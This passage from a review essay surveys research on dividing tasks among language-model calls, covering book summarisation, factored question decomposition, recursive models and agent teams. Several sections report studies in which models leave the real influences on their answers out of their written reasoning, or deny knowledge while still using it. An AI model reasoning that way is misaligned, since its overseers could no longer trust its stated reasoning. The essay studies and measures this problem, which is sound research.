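The model was also less bounded than its context limit suggests, because the limit restricts only what it reads for a piece of work, and it could still use what it had learned in training. When the researchers gave it a copy of *Harry Potter* with many of the names changed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with Voldemort. It also added characters from the *Hunger Games* trilogy to a summary of the prequel, where they do not appear. GPT-3 did extremely well on a set of questions about books and films without reading any summary.

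For claim (b), the tree made some facts in a summary easy to trace to the original passage. It is less clear whether dividing the work improved performance, because no model in the experiment could read an entire book, so there was no undivided version to compare. On BookSum, an existing set of book summaries, the large model beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. The 6-billion-parameter model only roughly matched those systems, so much of the large model's advantage probably came from its size.

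OpenAI's later work on AI assistance for human judges used a much shorter task, summarising what a text says about a topic. Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledged that people need only about 10 minutes to evaluate such a summary, and that the limits of assistance would show up only on harder tasks. Summarising a book is one such task, because people need help to judge the summary quickly.

### A split that nobody had to find

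The book experiment provides almost no evidence about the harder half of claim (a), because nobody in it had to find a decomposition. Labellers could not ask who a character was or ask to reread chapter 3. The cutting rule works because a book comes in order and a summary of the parts is an acceptable substitute for the whole. It would help little with a question such as why a character lied, which may depend on three passages far apart.

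A small trial suggests that a more specific purpose can help considerably. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and films and built a separate tree of summaries for each, with the question included at every step. The final summaries contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 when the model simply summarised. The text was divided in a similar way, but the question now guided what went into each summary. The model had to process the entire text again for every question, whereas a good decomposer might have gone straight to the relevant chapters.

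Wu and colleagues considered it an open question how many real tasks can be divided, citing Ought's film-review report. They used a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition, and left training a model that chooses its own to future work.

Having people write every summary in the tree would have separated the effects of dividing the task from the weaknesses of GPT-3. Wu and colleagues considered this too expensive for their training trees, but a small test would have been affordable. At the speeds in their study, people would take about 24 hours to summarise the 222 passages and another four to six to summarise the 24 higher pieces. That is a little over twice the time one person needs to read and summarise a book, far below the roughly twelvefold overhead in Mosaic, where participants had to devise the subquestions. Ten books would take about 290 hours, or two weeks' work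 at the rate Ought's participants had reached in October 2019. Wu and colleagues reported no such test, so it is unknown how well people would summarise a book divided by this rule.

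## A model answering each subquestion in a separate context, 2023

In OpenAI's experiment a program split the books, and in Ought's recipes a person decided how to split each task. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used a language model for this step too. The same model wrote the subquestions, answered each one in a fresh context where it could not see the original question, and combined the subanswers. All but one of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

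The researchers wanted to know whether answering each subquestion in a separate context makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful. A model that reasons step by step writes out a chain of thought before its final answer. A supervisor can learn something by checking this text only if it determines the answer. Earlier work had cast doubt on this by showing that models sometimes leave out what influenced them, and sometimes give the same answer even when someone shortens or alters the reasoning.

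Miles Turpin discusses the first problem in *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*. He and his co-authors gave models example questions where the correct option was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent, averaged over 13 tasks. Turpin thought that dividing problems could help, because a model that sees only one piece has less chance to steer the reasoning towards an answer it already favours. But he warned that a model could still divide the problem in a biased way.

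### One question, three methods

One example question asks for the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The options are James, Abdul-Jabbar, Brinson and Alcindor.

With ordinary chain of thought, the model writes that the record holder is LeBron James, that his wife is Savannah Brinson and that the answer is therefore Brinson. The question and the options are in its context throughout, so it could identify "Brinson" as the answer before writing the steps.

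In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model still works in one context but writes its reasoning as questions and answers. For example, it generates and answers a question about who holds the record, then one about the first name of LeBron James's wife, then one about Savannah James's maiden name.

Factored decomposition takes eight steps:

| Step | What the model sees | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
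| 1 | The question and the options | Three subquestions, two of them with gaps for earlier answers |
| 2 | Which NBA player has the all-time scoring record? | LeBron James |
| 3 | Its work from step 1 and the first subanswer | The other two subquestions, one now with LeBron James's name |
| 4 | Who is the wife of LeBron James? | Savannah James |
| 5 | Its work so far and the second subanswer | The last subquestion, now with Savannah James's name |
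| 6 | What is the maiden name of Savannah James? | Brinson |
| 7 | Its work so far and the third subanswer | A signal that it needs no more subquestions |
| 8 | The question, the options and all three subquestions with their answers | Brinson |

Steps 2, 4 and 6 each take place in a new context. At step 6, the prompt does not indicate that the original question was about basketball or that Brinson is one of four options.

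This example shows how the method should work. It is one of 14 that the researchers put in the prompts, and they edited some of the reasoning by hand. They also added examples to correct failures, such as subquestions that made no sense alone. The model therefore had a good deal of human guidance when it chose how to split a question. One example asks whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and its only subquestion is the original question.

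### The price in accuracy

The model had the same base as Claude 1.3, and Anthropic had trained it with human feedback to be helpful. The researchers tested it on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that need several facts or steps, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions. The researchers used only yes-or-no questions from HotpotQA.

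| Method | Average | HotpotQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or reasoning | 72.8% | 77.0% | 71.0% | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Examples, no reasoning | 79.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 88.0% | 74.7% |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 85.7% | 75.3% |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 77.3% |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 91.0% | 78.7% |

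Writing the reasoning as subquestions barely lowered accuracy, but answering them in separate contexts lowered it by another 3.8 percentage points. Ordinary chain of thought scored 6.3 points higher than giving the model examples without reasoning, and factored decomposition kept only a third of that gain. On OpenBookQA, factored decomposition scored 2.3 points lower than the examples alone, although a gap that small on 300 questions could be chance.

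Ought's participants would have recognized some of the errors. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no useful answer, and then repeated it instead of rewording it. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one option.

On a TruthfulQA question about when to watch out for vampires, the correct option is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. The model's subquestions were only about folklore. The subanswers, generated in separate contexts, included that vampires do not exist according to folklore, that they are active at night and that the phase of the moon affects them. The last subanswer was to watch out during a new moon. No option mentioned a new moon, so the model chose "dark places".

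### Testing whether the reasoning mattered

Because nobody could directly observe how the model reached its answers, Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed the reasoning or the prompt and measured the effect on the answer.

In the truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each step, starting with no steps at all, and asked for an answer each time. Tamera Lanham and colleagues had used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Let s(p) be the percentage of cases where the model already gives its eventual answer after a fraction p of the reasoning. The score is the area between this curve and 100 per cent:

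$$\int_0^1 \bigl(100-s(p)\bigr)\,dp$$

A model that always gives its final answer even without any reasoning scores 0. If it gives that answer 60 per cent of the time without reasoning, and the share rises steadily to 100 per cent as more reasoning is included, it scores 20.

For the corruption test, the researchers had the model put a mistake into one step and rewrite all the later steps. In one chain of thought, the model had correctly concluded that Bright Eyes and Disturbed are both American rock bands. After the altered step described Disturbed as a British hip hop band, the model changed its answer to no. The researchers repeated this for three steps of each piece of reasoning.

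The researchers also tested two biases. The first was Turpin's, in which (A) was the correct option in every example. In the second, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. They found essentially no mention of either bias in the reasoning they checked, so a drop in accuracy suggests that something outside the stated reasoning influenced the answer.

| Test | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
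|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when (A) was always correct in the examples | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |

Factored decomposition did best on every row, although the researchers attributed its gain in the third row to noise. But the separate contexts explain only part of the improvement. In the corruption test, most of the gain came from the question-and-answer format, which raised the share of changed answers from 9.6 to 28.7 per cent within a single context. Separating the contexts added about five points, some of which may be due to the wording of the prompt. At step 8, the prompt described the subanswers as carefully selected for accuracy and instructed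 the model to defer to them. The other two methods had no such instruction.

The benefit of isolation is clearest when the user suggests a wrong answer. Chain-of-thought decomposition did worse than ordinary chain of thought on this test, so breaking the question into subquestions gave no protection by itself. In a separate context, the model can't see the suggestion while it answers a subquestion, unless the subquestion repeats it. It still sees the suggestion when it writes the subquestions and chooses the final answer, which may explain the remaining drop of 9.2 points.

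*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the general problem as a shortcut, where information that matters for the answer goes straight from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, that information passes through the written steps. Separate contexts block the shortcut for the subanswers, but at step 8 the model's context includes the original question again.

Many of the mistakes also failed to change the model's answer. The researchers judged that over two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed it. With factored decomposition the answer changed in 33.6 per cent of cases, so at most about half of these errors had an effect. Sometimes the model corrected the mistake in later steps. In one chain of thought, an altered step contained the claim that seeing a full moon turns people into werewolves, but the model then generated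 new steps concluding that nothing special happens. The answer agreed with that conclusion, so the model had not simply ignored its written reasoning.

The loss of accuracy and the gain in faithfulness may partly be the same effect. When an isolated subanswer is wrong, a model that defers to it gets the question wrong but appears more faithful than one that overrules it from memory and gets the question right. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a similar conflict in training, where the rewards for faithfulness and correctness seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

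The researchers also gave the model questions about politics, philosophy and language research from users who first described their own views. An unbiased model would disagree with the user about half the time. This one disagreed in 14.7 per cent of its answers with factored decomposition and 4.7 per cent with chain of thought. The researchers did not count the higher rate as better faithfulness, because the subquestions had probably just left out the user's views. Using separate contexts can remove information the model needs in the same way that it removes a bias.

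### A different use of isolation

Ought isolated its participants to find out whether people with little time and context could still answer hard questions. Its main result was how accurately they answered despite the isolation. Radhakrishnan and colleagues isolated the subquestions to control what could influence the answers, and treated lost accuracy as a drawback. Their corruption test comes close to Stuhlmüller's standard that changing a step should change the result, so it is evidence about the inspection part of claim (b).

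A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on the other. In Ought's longest relay, a bug in the shared code probably contributed to the failure, so the written work mattered to the result. But the players did not show that bounded workers can solve such a problem. The model answered about four in five of the 2023 questions correctly without writing any reasoning, so its success with subquestions is weak evidence that division makes hard questions manageable. The questions were also short, and the model saw each one in full when it chose how to split it.

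### What a fresh context leaves in place

A Mosaic participant who had read only part of a passage could not know what the rest contained. The 2023 questions came without passages, so the model had to use facts from its training, which remain available in every new context. The separate contexts hid the original question, the options and the user's suggestion, but none of the facts needed to answer. A context limit therefore does not restrict a model in the same way that it restricts a person.

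At step 6, for instance, the model may connect Savannah James with LeBron James and infer why someone is asking. That does little harm here, but a model answering a subquestion about a famous novel may have learned its characters and plot in training, as OpenAI's book summariser had learned about Voldemort. A vague subquestion could also get a good answer because the model infers what the decomposer meant. Researchers might then overestimate how well the task can be divided into separate subquestions.

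Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models over 400 forecasting questions and told them to use only information from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before every model's training data ended, and the rest resolved later. The models did better on the questions whose outcomes they could have seen, though they should have done about equally well on both groups if they had followed the instruction. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap.

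Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were simply harder by comparing two models on the same questions from the end of 2024. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data did not, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. These results make leaked knowledge a more likely explanation than harder questions.

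*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can deny knowing something and still be influenced by it. Lee and colleagues had models play consumers who had never heard of a particular item, such as the food supplement psyllium husk. When asked, the models never claimed to know the real items. But they rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. The study did not test people, so some of this difference could come from how the names sound.

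*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes a possible remedy that was still being explored. A second model would estimate how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and the first model would use the fact with that probability. This could make the first model's answers resemble those of a less knowledgeable person, if the second model's estimates are right.

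People bring background knowledge too. A basketball fan can name the record holder at once, Mosaic participants needed a lifetime of reading to understand an SAT passage, and a judge in the film-review experiment may have seen the film. Ought did not want to exclude all of this knowledge. The assistants in its thought experiment are as capable as the person they help, and the copies in HCH know everything the original person knows. Bounded humans are limited in how much time they have and how much text they see, so background knowledge alone does not make a model a poor substitute for them.

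How much an answerer already knows still matters. In Ought's thought experiment, fifteen minutes is too short for a person to learn an unfamiliar field of physics, so the work has to be divided across the tree. A model that learned the physics in training doesn't have this problem. It is also easier to control for knowledge in people. A researcher can look for participants who haven't seen a film and will usually get an honest answer, but a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge. Unless the material is new or invented, it is therefore hard to tell how much of a model's success came from dividing the question and how much from memory.

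### Models trained to reason at length

Since 2024, developers have trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering and learn mainly from rewards for correct results. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) compared three early reasoning models with ordinary models. Chua and Evans added a cue to each question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. When the professor's opinion changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described its influence in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent for its ordinary counterpart.

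The improvement depended heavily on the cue. When users asked "Are you sure?", almost no model gave the challenge as a reason for changing its answer. Chua and Evans suggested that ordinary models may be less faithful because their training rewards reasoning that people like to read. As indirect evidence, they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses, and it gave higher scores to the ones that left out the cue's influence.

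*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether individual steps were necessary for the answer in 16 models. In general-purpose models, under 18 per cent of steps were necessary. In o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, 74 to 88 per cent were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24 per cent on the sixth, which used medical questions. Grok-4 was an exception among the reasoning models, because on a task about the sentiment of a text its steps mattered less in reasoning mode than outside it.

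By contrast, other results suggest that training for reasoning can make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reviews work by Jia and Mu, who found that models followed a corrupted step less often after such training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often made the reasoning of models that handle images and text less faithful, as judged by another model. In the forecasting study, reasoning models revealed less of their knowledge from after the cutoff but used it more. Almost 99 per cent of their written reasoning contained no such information, yet the gap in Brier scores between the two groups of questions was 0.097, compared with 0.067 for ordinary models.

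These studies measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. A model can depend on every step of a calculation and still fail to mention that a user's hint determined the answer it worked toward. Separate contexts are therefore still useful when a model reasons at length, because they can keep the hint out of the contexts where the subquestions are answered.

The studies all examine reasoning that a model writes within one context. A test in which reasoning models answer subquestions in separate contexts is hard to find, though one may exist. Such a test would be more complicated than the 2023 experiment, because a reasoning model may write pages of reasoning before it returns a short subanswer. The 2023 model could also reason before answering a subquestion, but it passed on only the subanswer. Corrupting only the subanswers would show whether the final answer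 depends on them, but not whether the reasoning behind each one is faithful. Researchers would also need harder questions, because truncating the reasoning has little effect when the model can answer correctly without it.

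## A million steps and recursive calls: divided work by models, 2025–2026

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) divided a puzzle into 1,048,575 steps, compared with three subquestions for the basketball question in the 2023 experiment. They gave each step to several separate model calls and got every step right, using more than three million calls in total. If each call had been a 90-second turn in Mosaic, people working at the pace Ought had reached in October 2019 would have needed about ten years.

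### One move per call

The puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models could write out the full solution for up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

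In the new system, MAKER, each call to the model produces only one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which a program passes to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering.

Little can get lost between calls because the next worker needs only the position and the previous move. The position is twenty numbers in three lists, far less than players in Relay had to hand over.

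The program requests each move at least three times and stops when one answer has three more votes than any other. It discards responses longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format and requests new ones, which takes little computation because each response contains only one move. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a confused model tends to ramble or break the format. In one response, the model overlooked that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves instead of one, and kept rechecking until it ran out of tokens. About one in ten responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones.

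### Why a million steps need votes

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all s steps right with probability

$$p^s$$

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 has about a 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ chance of completing s = 1,000,000 steps without an error. Even a model that averaged one mistake per million steps would finish without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

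To see how much voting helps, suppose each step has only two candidate answers and the votes are independent. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer finishes k ahead, with n wrong votes and n + k right ones. Its probability is pⁿ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ. If every vote is reversed, the wrong answer finishes k ahead, with probability pⁿ(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵏ. The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever n is. Every sequence that ends in the right answer has a mirror image of this kind, so the same ratio gives the odds that the vote picks the right answer. The probability of a correct step is therefore

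$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

and the probability of a million correct steps is this number raised to the power of a million. For p = 0.99:

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a given step is wrong | Chance that all 1,000,000 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single vote) | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.99 |

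Raising the lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and raises the chance of success from 36 to 99 per cent. Each vote added to the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of three because their model made fewer mistakes. With one error in a thousand steps, the formula gives a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the puzzle with a lead of three, but 35 per cent with a lead of two.

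Voting also works better on small pieces. If each call had to produce m moves, two answers would match only if all m moves did. According to the paper's cost formula, this multiplies the cost at a given k by 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With p = 0.99, the factor is 2.7 for 100 moves per call and about 23,000 for 1,000. The formula gives no credit for partly right answers, so it doesn't apply to a single model that can notice and correct its own mistakes.

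The assumption of two candidates is harmless, since the right answer wins more easily when wrong votes are spread over several answers. The assumption that votes are independent is more doubtful. Step 10,241 took 18 votes. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13, but in some responses the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a stack, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. The published examples of this mistake give the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so the program counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong votes and helped the correct answer win.

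If the model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one, voting makes things worse. When a single vote is right 40 per cent of the time, the first answer to lead by three votes is right only 23 per cent of the time. One step like this among a million would probably spoil the solution. Ought had the same problem with its film reviews when most judges found the same subclaims convincing. Discarding suspect responses seems to have helped, because it reduced the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

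### Who worked out the strategy

Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt. If the previous move did not involve disk 1, the model should move disk 1 one peg clockwise. If it did, the model should make the only legal move that leaves disk 1 where it is. Anyone who follows this rule solves the puzzle for any even number of disks without planning ahead. The researchers also decided in advance that each step would be a single move.

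They did this to test whether models can carry out a plan, apart from whether they can think of one. According to the paper, models given no strategy most often suggest this one, so a model could probably have supplied it. But Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle with published solutions, and the researchers acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve it.

The result is strong evidence for the performance part of claim (b) when someone already knows a good way to divide the task. It provides as little evidence about finding a good division as the 2018 experiment with a scripted expert did. Meyerson and colleagues ask whether there are important problems that nobody can divide this way, or where finding the division would take too much computation.

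They also ran a small test in which models divided the work themselves. Some calls proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, with a rule for combining the answers. Other calls voted on the proposals, and the system could repeat this on the smaller problems. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95 per cent of those with six digits. Ought's worked example, 351 × 5019, was also a long multiplication. But schools teach people to split multiplications, and the model had presumably seen many examples in training, so this is an easy test of whether a model can find a decomposition.

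### A model that splits its own input

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to divide much less regular material. OpenAI's program cut every book by the same rule, but in this paper the model writes a new program for each question.

The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model starts with the question and little information about the text beyond its length. It then writes code to search the text, print short extracts and send pieces to other model calls. The answers also come back as variables, so the main model can combine thousands of them without reading them all. The other calls answer directly at depth 1, but at depth 2 or 3 they can open their own sessions and divide the work further.

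The variable works like the pointers in Ought's taxonomy, which workers could pass on without opening. The main model is roughly like the person who has to find the risks in a hundred-page document after reading only a few pages, but it has a big advantage because it can search the entire text with one line of code.

For one question, GPT-5 had to find the winner of a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew, using 1,000 documents with 8.3 million tokens in total. It searched for "festival" and "beauty pageant", but also for "dinengdeng" (a Filipino stew), "Agoo" (a town) and "La Union" (a province), none of which appeared in the question. It found a promising passage, used another call to read it, and used two more to check the answer, which was correct. The run cost about eight cents. GPT-5's prior knowledge helped, since someone who had never heard of the dish would have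 had to start with vaguer searches.

### What the extra calls added

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks:

- CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code.
- BrowseComp-Plus, in this version, has 150 questions that require combining facts from several of 1,000 documents.
- OOLONG has 50 questions whose answers depend on nearly every line of a long list, for example how many entries belong to a certain category.
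- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks that require listing all pairs of users who meet some condition.

They used GPT-5 as the main model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the other calls. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task where they reported one:

| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in one context | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
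| Summarising whenever the context fills up | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, a coding tool, with the text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Python session without further calls | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

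The zero on BrowseComp-Plus is not a fair measure of undivided work, because the documents were far too long for GPT-5's context window of 272,000 tokens. The fourth row is a better comparison, because there the model could search and split the text with code but had to do all the reading itself. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored almost as well as the recursive versions, and OpenCode did slightly better than any of them. Most of the improvement on this task came from keeping the text outside the context and searching it, and dividing the reading between calls added little.

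The extra calls helped more when the model had to understand nearly every line. They raised the score from 36 to 56 on OOLONG and from 43.9 to 58 on OOLONG-Pairs, where deeper recursion raised it further to 76. The OOLONG-Pairs texts were only about 32,000 tokens long, so GPT-5 could have read them whole. The result is therefore better evidence for claim (b) than Ought's placebo recipe, where the paper often didn't fit into a single prompt. But the model working in a single context also had to write out every pair without code, and one answer had 10,731 pairs. Code alone raised the score from 0.1 to 43.9. The size of the remaining gain is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks.

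More depth did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on OOLONG at depth 1 and 26 at depth 2. It often made syntax errors in its code, and at greater depth the calls it started made them too. Without a warning about cost, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks. In one run it put together an answer, ignored it and kept working. With GPT-5, the typical recursive run was cheaper than a single call, but the average was higher because a few runs went on much longer.

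### The model's own splits and a plan written by people

The main model got its general approach from its instructions, which suggested looking at the text, cutting it into sensible chunks, asking a question about each and combining the answers. The instructions also included worked examples. Zhang and colleagues found that such examples greatly improved the first split and the final score on OOLONG, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks.

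A further experiment used LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems made up of linked subproblems. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with and without written advice on how to divide them:

| Method | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One context | 38.7% | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% |
| One context, with advice | 28.6% | 37.0% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% |
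| Recursive | 50.6% | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| Recursive, with advice | 65.6% | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The advice was to have one call list the subproblems and how they depend on each other, without solving any. The main model should then send out each subproblem as soon as the answers it needs are ready, and check every result before using it.

Without this advice, the recursive version did far worse than a single context in maths and computer science, but with the advice it beat the unadvised single context in all five subjects. GPT-5.2 could therefore carry out a good division much more reliably than it could come up with one, even though the subproblems were already in the text. Besides improving the splits, the advice told the model to stop trying to solve the problems with its own code. In maths, the best score came from following similar advice in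 a single context.

Models may get better at dividing work with training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing unrelated tasks, and its scores as a recursive model rose by a median of 28 per cent. Ought had hoped for something similar when it trained GPT-2 on human decompositions. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies training with a stricter rule, closer to Ought's. The model working on a subproblem sees only that subproblem's context and returns only its answer to the call that assigned it.

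### When a team does better than one model

By 2026, developers no longer had to divide long tasks simply because models were weak. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That success rate is far below what a million steps without an error would require, so dividing the work may still be worthwhile for reliability. But the alternative is now a single capable model with access to its earlier work.

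Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams of agents, which are models that act in several steps using tools such as web search. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their results. In the other three, the agents discussed the task, reported to a coordinator, or did both. Kim and colleagues gave single agents more rounds of work to match the total allowed to a team.

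| Task | Success of single agents | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

On average, teams made almost no difference (−0.3 per cent), but this average combines very large gains and very large losses. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and a coordinator could combine their findings. These subquestions are self-contained, so no agent has to wait for another. In Minecraft, a single agent needed three turns to build a wall, one each to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory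 to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages between agents used up part of the budget.

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in Minecraft to its sequential structure, where each step depends on the one before. That can't be the whole explanation, because Tower of Hanoi is just as sequential and MAKER solved it by splitting it into single steps. MAKER's calls could pass on the complete state in a few numbers, followed a plan that was known to work, and had no fixed budget to share. How much a worker has to pass on and whether anyone knows where to divide the task seem to matter at least as much as whether the task is sequential.

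The paper also offers a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The rule fits only loosely. One kind of team did better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents were well above the threshold, and a coordinated team did much worse on command-line tasks, where single agents were below it. The statistical model behind the rule explains about 37 per cent of the variation in results it was not fitted to. The software and command-line results also rest on only 20 tasks per set-up.

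Most of the evidence from 2026 favours the single model when both sides get the same resources. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several facts, given equal budgets of reasoning tokens. The paper explains this with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If one agent reads a context C and passes a message M to another, then M can't contain more information about the correct answer Y than C did:

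$$I(Y;M)\le I(Y;C)$$

The inequality limits how much information the second agent can receive, but not how well either agent uses the information it has. A model that reads long texts badly may do better with a short, relevant message, even though the message contains less information. That is probably why dividing the reading helped on OOLONG.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) gives a similar result for 134 household tasks in a text simulation. With the same number of model calls, a team with a planner, an executor and a critic succeeded at about two more tasks than a single agent (1.5 percentage points), a difference that could easily be chance. When the team got two to three times as much computing power, it tied with the single agent.

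*PACE* (2026) pools results from many such studies. In 358 comparisons between a team and one ordinary answer from a single model, the team scored higher in 37 per cent, and its score was on average 3.2 percentage points lower. One study supplied 180 of these comparisons, and the average difference shrinks to one point when every study counts equally. The paper sorts the results that favoured teams into four groups: those with incomplete controls for computing power, those where the single model had to stop reasoning very early, those where the team had an outside check on its answers, and those from tasks that split into parallel parts, like the financial analysis.

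Whether a split helps can also depend on the model. *WybeCoder* (2026) compares two ways of writing programs and proofs of their correctness. Splitting the work into subgoals was significantly better than one continuous attempt for Gemini-3, but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude models. People could easily follow the divided version's progress from one subgoal to the next, which supports the inspection part of claim (b) even where performance suffered.

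*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) treats the choice as a trade-off between two kinds of error. A model becomes less reliable as it gets further into a long task, and starting afresh avoids this, but every handover can lose something. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a mistake is 0.01 per cent at the first step, 0.02 per cent at the second and so on. A second system starts afresh every five steps, but each handover fails 1 per cent of the time. The chances of finishing without an error are then:

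| Steps in the task | One continuous attempt | Five-step pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 96% |
| 40 | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 60% | 80% |

Dividing a task starts to improve results at 40 steps. If a newer model's errors build up half as fast and handovers stay equally risky, that threshold rises to 80 steps. A developer who divided a 60-step task for the old model would then get better results by giving the new one the whole task.

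## The same tasks given to people and to models

Since Ought's human experiments ended, most of the evidence about divided work has come from models. That evidence would also apply to people if people and models found the same pieces easy and made the same mistakes. Several studies have put people and models in the same role, but mostly as judges of someone else's argument rather than as workers who divide up a question.

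### Models in place of a crowd

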